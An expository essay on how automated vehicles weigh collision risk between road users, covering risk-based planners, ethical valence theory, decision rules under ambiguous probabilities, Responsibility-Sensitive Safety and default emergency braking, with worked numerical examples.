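The value of *r* is also uncertain. An error in the pedestrian's position could put the predicted collision on the wrong side of the legal boundary, and misclassifying the pedestrian could put the boundary in the wrong place. The car also can't tell whether someone ran into the road carelessly or to escape an attacker, a difference that Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge matters morally. They leave the size of *r* for each violation to future research.

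### What the rules need from the estimates

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, *R*<sub>max</sub>. If any trajectories stay within this limit, the planner chooses only among them. For example, a car should stay behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the limit. If no trajectory stays within the limit, the planner compares them all on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the limit, because they think society should agree on it. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023), a follow-up by Geisslinger, Trauth and others, reports from 2,000 simulated scenarios that lowering the limit can reduce risk.

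Suppose no person's risk may exceed 0.025. Braking exceeds this limit, at 0.030, and swerving doesn't, at 0.020, so the car swerves whatever the weights and the exponent are. With a limit of 0.05 both options are acceptable, and with a limit of 0.01 neither is, so in both cases the car chooses using the cost function.

Ranking by total risk and applying the equality rule require only correct ratios, because an error that changes both people's risks by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. A limit requires correct absolute levels. Suppose the true risks are 0.015 for braking and 0.010 for swerving. Both are within the limit of 0.025, and with equal weights and an exponent of 3 the car should brake. But if the car computes the risk of braking as 0.030, which exceeds the limit, it swerves.

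The weighted sum also requires the collision probabilities themselves to be correct, not just their ratio, because they affect *J*<sub>B</sub> and *J*<sub>E</sub> but not *J*<sub>M</sub>. With an exponent of 5 and no limit, the planner brakes in the running example. If the system overestimates both collision probabilities by a factor of 2.1, their ratio is unchanged but the planner swerves.

The greatest-harm rule ignores the probability of each collision, so it gives the same answer if the cyclist's true collision probability is 0.07 and not 0.04. But someone still has to decide which collisions count as possible. A normal distribution never falls to exactly zero, so there is a tiny computed chance of hitting the cyclist even if the car stays in its lane. If the planner counts that chance, both options could have a greatest harm of 0.50 and tie under the rule. If the planner ignores probabilities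 below 0.05, the cyclist no longer counts and the rule favours swerving. The formula contains no cut-off, so the developers' choice of one could determine whom the car endangers. A wrong prediction can also remove someone from the calculation, as happened in Tempe whenever the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path.

### The test in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some reproduce recorded traffic and others are deliberately dangerous. The researchers gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers left responsibility out of the evaluation.

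Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest in each group of road users. The ethical planner gave other road users lower risks than the selfish planner did, especially pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people. The car's own risk was similar with both. The researchers conclude that the ethical planner shifts risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and that the risk to vulnerable road users falls by more than the car's risk rises.

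The simulated collisions support this conclusion less well, because the total harm to vulnerable road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the gap between computed risk and simulated harm to unavoidable inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible. A larger simulation might still reveal a benefit if there were too few accidents, but if the risk model is inaccurate, the planner may be reducing a risk estimate that is only weakly related to injuries.

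The lower computed risks are weak evidence by themselves, because a planner designed to reduce a number will usually reduce it whether or not the number is accurate. Simulated collisions are a better check on the collision probabilities, but they can't check the harm values, because the harm of each simulated collision has to come from a model.

There is some reason to doubt the planner's predictions, which came from Wale-Net, a neural network that Geisslinger and others had developed. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same network in a different planner and noticed that it often predicted physically impossible motion and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments. When a prediction required an impossible acceleration, they assumed instead that the vehicle would keep its speed and rate of turn. They did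 not report how often this happened, so it's unclear how much the problem affected the Munich results.

Other researchers can repeat the Munich test with the institute's published code, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* (TUMFTM). Running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes. When the Technical University of Munich publicised the planner, it had validated the software only in simulation and planned to test it in street traffic with its research vehicle EDGAR.

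### Kirchmair and Paulo's critique

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, responded to the planner in the journal that published it. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise their critique as saying that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, describe it as a complaint about transparency, namely that it is unclear how the designers selected the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit legal and social expectations.

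The greatest-harm rule takes a principle from Rawls out of context. Rawls was asking which basic institutions a society should have, and he imagined people choosing them without knowing what position they would occupy or how likely each position was, so it made some sense for them to focus on the worst one. An automated vehicle, however, has already estimated the probabilities that the rule ignores.

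Conflict between principles is not necessarily a fault. Geisslinger combines them so that each can correct the others, as they do in the running example. However, a weighted sum always produces an answer, even when nobody can give a moral reason for it. If the planner brakes at an exponent of 6 and swerves at 7, neither concern for total risk nor concern for the worst-off explains the change.

Medical ethics has a similar dispute, and Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress ask doctors to balance four principles, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding harm. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser object that no one can use a list of principles to decide what to do when the principles conflict.

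Suryana and colleagues show how much can depend on the weights, even in everyday traffic. In their simulation, a car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. The researchers score each option for a policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest, partly because a cyclist's comfort falls when a car follows closely for long. Other weights change the order. Many people would reject a rule that recommends an illegal, close pass, even if its weights are equal.

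Geisslinger proposes taking the weights from a public survey. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Kirchmair and Paulo, in a later book, also argue that the people must decide whom self-driving cars should save. Public agreement on the weights would make the choice more legitimate, but it would not correct an inaccurate collision probability or harm value.

### Claims in place of totals

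Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) earlier proposed ethical valence theory, which doesn't add up harm across people, in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In this theory, every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it to protect that kind of person. The designers choose a moral profile, which determines how the car combines claims and valences.

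Under the risk-averse altruism profile, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its own occupants in severe danger. Under threshold egoism, it protects its occupants unless this puts someone with a higher valence in severe danger. Danger counts as severe above a delta-v of 7.78 m/s for a frontal vehicle collision and 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian. Evans and colleagues took these limits from earlier crash research, which typically sets them where the chance of a MAIS3+ injury reaches 10 percent.

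In their worked example, an automated vehicle has to hit another car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the automated vehicle's occupants have the lowest. The outcome depends on speed:

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 15 m/s, every option exceeds the severe limit, so each car abandons its profile's first priority, and the altruistic car protects its occupants while the egoistic car protects the people outside. At 7.5 m/s, each car keeps its first priority because the delta-v is below the limits whether it hits the wall (6.07 m/s) or the pedestrian (5.63 m/s).

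A small error near a limit can therefore reverse the choice. Under risk-averse altruism, the car in this example would hit the wall if it estimated the delta-v of that impact at 7.7 m/s, but would hit the pedestrian if it estimated 7.9 m/s. On a gradual injury curve, those two delta-v values would give nearly the same injury risk.

The probabilities in the example are fixed assumptions. A manoeuvre usually has a 0.8 chance of going as planned and a 0.1 chance of ending up on each neighbouring path, and the car knows everyone's position exactly. If the car steers towards the pedestrian at 15 m/s, the expected harm to its occupants is 2.46. Hitting the pedestrian does them no harm in this model, but the car has a 0.1 chance of hitting the other car instead and a 0.1 chance of hitting the wall. These harm figures are delta-v multiplied by a vulnerability factor, so they are not probabilities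 of injury and can exceed 1.

Evans and colleagues accept that harm estimates will remain approximate. They consider it an advantage that the theory doesn't rely completely on these estimates, since a person's valence stays the same even if the car misjudges the impact speed. But the car must identify each person's category to assign a valence. Their sample ranking uses age, which the car would have to guess, and they note that Germany's ethics commission forbids distinctions based on age.

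The theory also needs a way to recognise a dilemma, since it applies only if every available action would endanger the occupants, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. In the running example neither collision is certain, so the developers would have to decide how likely a collision must be to count. If both 0.30 and 0.04 count, the car faces a dilemma. If the pedestrian and the cyclist also have the same valence, the car protects the one who would suffer the worse injury, so it brakes to spare the cyclist. If only probabilities above 0.05 count, swerving counts as endangering nobody, and if it is also legal, the car swerves without applying the theory. The Munich planner's greatest-harm rule has the same cut-off problem.

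### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) add the viewpoint of other road users. They argue that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, because one may be more vulnerable or may know less about what the other will do. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have data showing that it has enough room to pull in, but the other driver doesn't know this.

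For each nearby road user, their planner therefore computes a risk from the car's viewpoint and another from that road user's viewpoint. It averages each kind over all nearby road users and adds up the results over the next few seconds, usually giving later moments less weight. This gives an egoistic cost *J*<sub>e</sub> and an altruistic cost *J*<sub>a</sub>. The collective cost is their average:

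$$J_c=\frac{J_e+J_a}{2}$$

The researchers compared planners that minimised each of these costs while following a planned route. They used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The altruistic planner had the highest collective risk cost because it put the car in much more danger but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did.

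The collective planner's behaviour also depended on how predictable the car was to other drivers. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when their uncertainty about the car was low, but slowed down and used a larger gap further back when their uncertainty was moderate or high. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as socially desirable. This behaviour relies on greater uncertainty raising the computed risk, but probability dilution could reverse that effect if the uncertainty became large enough.

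These results have much the same limits as those of the Munich test. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the percentages refer to computed risk costs, not to collisions or injuries. Few good models exist yet of what other drivers expect the car to do, so the researchers set three levels of uncertainty by hand. They also calculated severity in a similar way from both viewpoints, so the simulations mostly tested differences in uncertainty rather than vulnerability.

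Tolksdorf and colleagues claim that the Munich planner accounts for differences in neither uncertainty nor severity. They are right about uncertainty, but the Munich harm model does account for severity by giving each road user a separate harm value based on the masses involved and whether a vehicle protects them.

A collision between two road users happens to both or to neither, so it is equally likely for both, even if they see the situation differently. The car's estimate accounts for its own plan, which makes it a better basis for predicting the collision than a guess at what the other driver knows. The other driver's uncertainty still matters because a surprised driver may brake or swerve and cause a collision that the estimate didn't account for. Testing for that would require simulated drivers who react.

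## Choosing when the probabilities themselves are in doubt

The planners described so far use a single number for each collision probability, even when the evidence for it is poor. In the running example, the car swerves because the system estimates the cyclist's collision probability at 0.04, and braking would be better only if that probability were above 0.06. If the developers know that the true figure could be 0.02 or 0.12, it isn't obvious that the car should still swerve.

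### The case for using only the average

Suppose the developers have a credence of 0.8 that the cyclist's true collision probability is 0.02 and a credence of 0.2 that it is 0.12. The average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.04. With a harm value of 0.50, the expected harm of swerving is 0.020, the same as if they were sure the probability was 0.04. Braking has an expected harm of 0.030, so minimizing expected harm still favors swerving.

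The spread makes no difference because expected harm is linear in the probability. For a fixed harm value *H* and an uncertain probability *p*,

$$E[pH] = H\,E[p]$$

Over 1,000 encounters like this one, swerving would seriously injure 20 people on average and braking 30. A developer who makes the car brake just because the 0.04 estimate is doubtful should expect ten additional serious injuries. This is a strong argument, and anyone who thinks doubt should change the choice has to explain what the argument leaves out.

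One limit of the formula is that it treats the harm value as fixed. Suppose a collision probability of 0.12 would mean that the cyclist is riding faster than the system estimates, so her harm value would be 0.90, compared with 0.40 if the probability is 0.02. The average probability is still 0.04 and the average harm value is still 0.50, but the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.028, which is 40 percent higher than the product of those averages. The planner can still use an average, but it has to multiply probability by harm in each case before averaging.

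### When the average is biased

The argument also depends on the average being right. If the developers' credence in 0.12 should have been above 0.4, the average would exceed 0.06 and the car should brake. Credences of 0.2 and 0.4 can be hard to tell apart when they are based on a few unusual encounters.

Choosing the option with the lowest estimated risk creates its own bias, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose a planner considers ten ways to swerve, each with a true risk of 0.020, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.012 on average, because the planner tends to select a trajectory whose risk it has underestimated. If it considers fewer ways to brake in lane, it will tend to underestimate the risk of braking by less, which biases the comparison toward swerving.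 The effect is smaller in practice because similar trajectories tend to have similar errors.

The remedy for both problems is to keep minimising expected harm but to calculate that average better, for example by moving extreme estimates towards the typical value for such manoeuvres.

### What the car could learn by slowing down

Uncertainty about the probabilities matters more if the car can still gather more information before it must commit to a maneuver. *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings article, argues that automated vehicles make a sequence of decisions in a changing environment, which a single trolley choice doesn't capture.

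Suppose the car could find out, by slowing down briefly, whether the cyclist's collision probability is 0.02 or 0.12. It would swerve if the probability were 0.02, with an expected harm of 0.010, and brake if it were 0.12, with an expected harm of 0.030. The expected harm before it finds out is 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.030 = 0.014, compared with 0.020 for swerving at once. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds less than 0.006 to the expected harm. If the developers were already certain that the probability was 0.04, the delay would have no such benefit.

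A less reliable observation justifies less delay. If the extra observation gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the expected harm falls to 0.0184, so waiting for it is justified only if the delay adds no more than 0.0016 to the expected harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from Frank Jackson that shows why a cautious option can be right. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which brings partial relief, or with drug B or C. One of those two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90 and the others have 0. She should prescribe A even though she knows one of the others would work better. Slowing down early is often a choice of this kind. It usually turns out to have been unnecessary,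 but it has little downside and avoids the worst outcomes.

This is consistent with the case for using the average, which is all that matters once the car has to choose. The spread matters earlier, while the car can still reduce it.

### The same error in every car

Cars with the same software share its errors, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes. Suppose a fleet faces the cyclist choice 1,000 times and always swerves. If the errors in different encounters are independent, the cars will hit about 40 cyclists, with a 95 percent chance that the number is between 28 and 52. If the doubt is about one model that all the cars use, they will hit either about 20 cyclists or about 120. With the harm value of 0.50, swerving would then cause either about 10 or about 60 serious injuries, compared with 30 for braking.

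The average is 20 serious injuries for both fleets, so a planner that minimises expected harm treats them alike. Krügel, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes that many people would give major disasters more weight than their expected harm, which a strict expected-utility rule doesn't permit. It is unclear whether that attitude applies here, since 60 injuries spread over months and cities are not a disaster in the usual sense.

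Shared errors are a better reason for caution at the start, because developers can learn from them. After 100 swerves, they would expect about 2 collisions if the true probability is 0.02 and about 12 if it is 0.12, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. If they then switched to braking in the case of the higher probability, the expected number of serious injuries over all 1,000 encounters would fall from 20 to about 14.6. But this evidence would come from collisions with cyclists, which is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't require collisions and to introduce a new model in a few cars first.

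### Ellsberg's urn

Some people want to avoid unknown probabilities even when there is nothing to learn and no bias to correct. The standard example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When people choose between a bet that pays $100 if they draw red and one that pays $100 if they draw black, many choose red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same $100, many choose "black or yellow", because they know that 60 balls will win.

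No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first suggests that black is less likely than red and the second suggests that black is more likely. The pattern also violates a postulate of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory was the leading account of rational choice under uncertainty. Both bets in the second pair win on yellow, so under Savage's postulate yellow shouldn't affect which bet is better.

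Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people make such choices deliberately and don't want to conform to Savage's postulates. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion, where ambiguity means that the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, survey later research and emphasise that the attitude conflicts with the idea that ordinary probabilities can represent people's beliefs at all.

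The urn example shows that ambiguity aversion can be consistent and carefully thought out, but it doesn't show that a car should be designed to act on it. Unlike a gambler, who risks only their own money by avoiding the unknown mixture, a car that avoids the uncertain danger to the cyclist increases the expected harm to the pedestrian.

### Rules for choosing with a range

Suppose the developers can't justify any credences and can only give ranges. The pedestrian's collision probability if the car brakes is between 0.25 and 0.35, and the cyclist's if it swerves is between 0.02 and 0.12. Multiplying by the harm values of 0.10 and 0.50 gives a range of expected harm for each option:

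| | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Highest expected harm | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Greatest regret | 0.025 | 0.035 |

The best-known rule selects the option whose worst expected value, over all the probabilities in the set, is best. Here that means comparing 0.035 with 0.060, so the car brakes. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989.

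Minimax regret, which Savage introduced in 1951, selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the other would have. The greatest regret from braking is 0.035 − 0.010 = 0.025, which occurs if the pedestrian's probability is 0.35 and the cyclist's is 0.02. The greatest regret from swerving is 0.060 − 0.025 = 0.035, so the car brakes again.

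Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If *w* is the weight of the worst case, the car compares

$$0.025 + 0.010\,w \quad\text{(braking)} \qquad\text{with}\qquad 0.010 + 0.050\,w \quad\text{(swerving)}$$

Braking has the lower value when *w* is above 0.375. It has the lower value even with equal weights, because the middle of the cyclist's range is 0.07, well above the best estimate of 0.04. The result of Hurwicz's rule does not depend on where in the range the best estimate lies.

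Ellsberg's own rule gives the best estimate a weight ρ, which reflects the decision-maker's confidence in it, and gives the remaining weight, 1 − ρ, to the worst case. Braking has a value of 0.030ρ + 0.035(1 − ρ) and swerving 0.020ρ + 0.060(1 − ρ), so the car brakes if ρ is below about 0.71. Of these rules, Ellsberg's probably suits a planner best, because it becomes the ordinary rule when confidence is complete and moves towards the worst case as confidence falls.

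Other views leave the choice open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one on which it is indeterminate what someone ought to do when the probabilities don't settle which option is better. A more permissive view allows any option that is better under at least one probability in the set, so it would allow either braking or swerving. Leaving the choice open may reflect the evidence accurately, but a programmer still has to make the car do one or the other.

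### Excessive caution and the choice of range

The worst-case rule can be far too cautious. Suppose the developers have good evidence for assigning a credence of 0.99 to the cyclist's probability being 0.02 and 0.01 to its being 0.12. The expected harm of swerving is then 0.0105. A planner that uses only the ends of the range still brakes, even though braking has nearly three times the expected harm of swerving.

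A defender can reply that the rule is meant for cases where nobody can justify a credence such as 0.99, and that developers who can justify one should use it. A defender can also reply that the rule doesn't always favour stopping, because stopping has a bad worst case if another car is close behind. Both replies are reasonable, but they confine the rule to cases of real ignorance. In 1956 Ellsberg himself criticised a related worst-case rule for games as suitable only for someone who is forced to play and wants to lose as little as possible.

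The answer also depends on where the developers draw the limits. With everything else unchanged, the upper limit for the cyclist determines what each rule recommends:

| Cyclist's upper limit | Worst case | Minimax regret | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve at any weight |
| 0.09 | Brake | Swerve | Brake if the worst case has a weight above 0.60 |
| 0.12 | Brake | Brake | Brake if the worst case has a weight above 0.375 |

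If the developers can't rule out any probability, both ranges run from 0 to 1 and the worst cases equal the harm values, 0.10 and 0.50. The rule then gives the same result as the Munich planner's greatest-harm term.

The worst case depends entirely on the least likely value that someone decided to include in the range, whereas a small change in a credence changes the average only slightly. Defenders of using the worst case can point out that credences are partly a matter of judgment too. Developers could also set the range by a method fixed in advance, such as using a 95 percent interval from test data, and check whether other reasonable intervals change the choice. But a range based on test data leaves out any error that the tests didn't reveal.

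Ambiguity aversion may also be unfair to people who are easy to see. Suppose the car must endanger one of two pedestrians with equal harm values and an average collision probability of 0.10 each. One is in plain view, with a range of 0.09 to 0.11, and the other is half hidden, with a range of 0.02 to 0.25. The worst-case rule steers towards the pedestrian in plain view, though probability dilution can instead send the car towards the hidden one. A consistent preference for endangering visible people would penalise anyone who wears reflective clothing, so developers would need a better justification for it than their discomfort with wide ranges.

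### Imposing risk on someone else

All of these rules treat the choice as if one person faced all the possible harms. Hansson objects that how much risk one person may have to bear to protect another is a moral question, which decision theory can't settle alone. Krügel reports that Hansson also rejects the simplest alternative, a duty never to increase anyone's risk of harm, because it would make ordinary social life almost impossible. Hansson instead proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which may be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

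Swerving exposes the cyclist to a danger she didn't face before. She might benefit from a practice of swerving whenever it lowers expected harm, because on other days she is the pedestrian. But if the model consistently underestimates the danger to cyclists, people who cycle every day will lose more from the practice than they gain. Hansson's test therefore gives developers a reason to care about shared errors even if those errors don't change total harm.

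One way to protect such a right is to limit the risk to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any particular limit seems arbitrary and that limits can give strange results when risks add up. Suppose nobody may face a risk above 0.01. A car may then expose 20 people to a risk of 0.009 each, with 0.18 expected serious injuries, but may not expose one person to a risk of 0.011. When the estimate is uncertain, the developers must also decide which figure the limit applies to. Swerving meets the earlier limit of 0.025 on the best estimate but exceeds it on the upper estimate of 0.060.

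In *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, Lundgren (2021) uses similar considerations to argue against Keeling's view that we can first settle the value of each outcome and then apply expected utility. He argues that uncertainty itself needs moral evaluation. For instance, the right speed for a car depends on how certain we must be that it can identify and avoid whatever is near its path. Lundgren adds that Keeling seems to have changed his position since.

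Lundgren also argues that if three factors matter morally and a machine can detect only two, it will treat some situations as equivalent when they aren't, however good its moral theory is. This is only partly an objection to averaging. If cyclists often turn after a hand signal that the cameras can't see, crash and traffic records already include those turns, and a good average reflects them. If nobody has thought of a factor, as may have happened with the towed pickup, it is missing from both the average and the range. Adding sensors or data could help, but Lundgren notes that this has drawbacks, including for privacy.

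Krügel proposes asking the people who bear a risk how much of it is acceptable. In one study, 1,807 people in Germany moved a self-driving car sideways between two other road users to set its distance from each. On average they left more room for the vehicle with more people in it, and slightly more for a cyclist than for a car with one occupant. The display showed the collision probabilities as red bars, so the study shows how people weigh the likelihood of a collision against its severity, but not how they would respond if the probabilities were in doubt.

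### Bounds in place of probabilities

Another approach is to make assumptions about what other road users could reasonably do, and to design the car so that it can't cause a collision as long as those assumptions hold. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Under its five rules, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also be careful where it can't see well, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

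For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rule about the vehicle ahead becomes a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is now the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub> while the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub>. If the gap falls below *d*<sub>min</sub>, the rear car must accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof for motion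 along the lane.

The proof holds only within the assumed bounds. Suppose both cars are travelling at 12 m/s, with invented values of 0.5 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for *a* and 5 m/s² for *b*<sub>min</sub>. The required distance then depends on how hard the front car might brake:

| Assumed hardest braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 11.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 14.2 m |
| 10 m/s² | 16.0 m |
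| No limit | 23.2 m |

If the developers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10, the rear car can be 1.8 metres too close and would then hit it at about 4 m/s. If they assume no limit, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent normal traffic and argue that regulation should set the bounds. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a society accepts.

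The uncertainty is therefore in the bounds. Assuming a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s² means treating harder braking as rare enough to ignore, even though no probability appears in the formula. The formula also needs measured speeds and distances, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat errors in those measurements separately. While the software in Tempe predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path, RSS would have helped only if its rules had replaced that prediction with a wider set of possible movements.

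Reachable sets apply the same idea to every direction of movement. A reachable set contains all the positions that a road user could occupy at a given time, within assumed limits on speed and acceleration, and the planner keeps the car out of all of them. Greater uncertainty can only enlarge the set, so there is no probability dilution. But the assumed limits have a large effect on how the car drives. Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the car's path, and the car must be able to stop before they could reach it. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² without delay, it can travel at no more than 7 m/s (25 km/h) if the assumed limit on pedestrian speed is 2 m/s, and no more than 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) if the limit is 3 m/s. De Groot and colleagues chose a probabilistic planner because, they note, the full set of possibilities is often unavailable or leads to overly cautious plans.

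IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, a safety model should consider in common situations. It doesn't set numerical values for them, so developers or regulators have to decide how unlikely a movement must be before the car may ignore it.

Bounds are easier to check than collision probabilities. Researchers can measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² without waiting for crashes. *Slow Down, Move Over* also derives monitors from the formal model to measure whether simulated driving agrees with it, which could reveal when an assumption fails. Because the bounds are fixed in advance, the public can discuss them.

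Rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) are less useful once someone has to be put at risk. RSS requires a car in a dangerous situation to make an evasive manoeuvre if another road user has responded improperly and a suitable manoeuvre exists. The manoeuvre must not break the car's obligations to anyone else. If swerving would break its obligations to the cyclist, RSS forbids it, whether her collision probability is 0.02 or 0.12. If swerving is within the rules, RSS doesn't compare her harm value with the pedestrian's. When it checks the manoeuvre, it assumes that the other road user will continue their current motion, so the car still relies on a prediction.

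### Doubt about moral theory

Developers may know every probability and still be unsure whether minimising expected harm is right. This is moral uncertainty, whereas doubt about how likely a collision with the cyclist is would be factual uncertainty. The philosophers Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim argued in 2017 that people who program automated vehicles also face moral uncertainty and need a way to act under it. They favoured weighting each moral theory's recommendations by how much confidence the theory deserves.

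William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord examine this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), under the name of maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory. Suppose the developers have a credence of 0.7 in a theory on which only expected harm matters, and 0.3 in one on which steering into someone is three times as bad as failing to avoid them. The badness of swerving is 0.020 on the first theory and 0.060 on the second, while the badness of braking is 0.030 on both. The expected badness of swerving is therefore 0.7 × 0.020 + 0.3 × 0.060 = 0.032, compared with 0.030 for braking, so the car should brake, even though the developers think the theory on which swerving is better is probably right.

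The calculation assumes that wrongness under the two theories can be compared on a common scale, which is hard to justify. If steering into someone were 100 times as bad under the second theory, a credence of just over 0.5 percent in that theory would be enough to make the car brake. An extreme theory can therefore determine the decision even when credence in it is very low.

Lundgren quotes MacAskill and Ord as arguing that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way when moral theories can be compared. In a vehicle, though, factual uncertainty varies from one encounter to the next, and a better view of a cyclist can reduce it. Sensors can't resolve moral uncertainty about whether steering into someone is worse than failing to avoid them, so people have to settle that question before the car is on the road.

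They also have to decide whose credences count. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that work on machine ethics usually combines values and factual uncertainty, while work on aligning AI with human values tends to combine many people's views, often without stating how. The calculation above would use the same number whether an engineer had 0.3 credence in a moral theory or 30 percent of people surveyed endorsed it. But using the survey would make the decision more legitimate, as it would for the Munich planner's weights.

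## Braking in lane as the default

Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving the car a default manoeuvre, an emergency action fixed before the car is on the road. This is usually braking hard while staying in lane. A car with this default never steers towards the cyclist in the running example, so it doesn't need to estimate the probability of hitting her. But if the estimates in that example are right, braking in lane has a higher expected harm than swerving. The case for the default therefore depends on how often such estimates are wrong, and on whether steering towards someone is worse than failing to avoid a person who is already in the way.

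### Energy and grip

Braking helps almost regardless of what is ahead, so it usually helps even if the classifier is wrong. A car that starts at 12 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s² for 7 metres loses about 68 percent of its kinetic energy, whether the object is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a parked van. The main exceptions are dangers from behind and crossings that the car could clear by keeping its speed. A swerve helps only if the new path is clear, the road surface is as expected and other people move roughly as predicted.

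*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) adds an argument from physics. Braking and steering both use the tyres' limited grip, so a car that steers hard has to brake less and will hit anything in its new path at a higher speed. It is also more likely to skid, and sliding tyres grip less than rolling ones. If the car spins, something may hit it from the side, where it protects its occupants less. Davnall cites a 3 percent risk of death for the driver in frontal impacts that change the car's velocity by 30 mph (48 km/h), and a 25 percent risk when the same change comes from an impact on the driver's side.

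Davnall concludes that if only one vehicle is involved, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. This is too strong for high speeds. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but the distance a car covers while moving sideways grows only in proportion to speed. The table assumes that the car has 7 m/s² of grip and uses all of it either to stop or to move 2 metres sideways:

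| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 10.3 m | 9.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 28.6 m | 15.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 64.3 m | 22.7 m |

A real swerve needs more room, because the car takes time to respond to steering and then has to straighten up. Even so, a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) could probably steer around some obstacles that it couldn't stop for. At 12 m/s a swerve gains almost nothing, so Davnall's advice is much better for city streets than for motorways.

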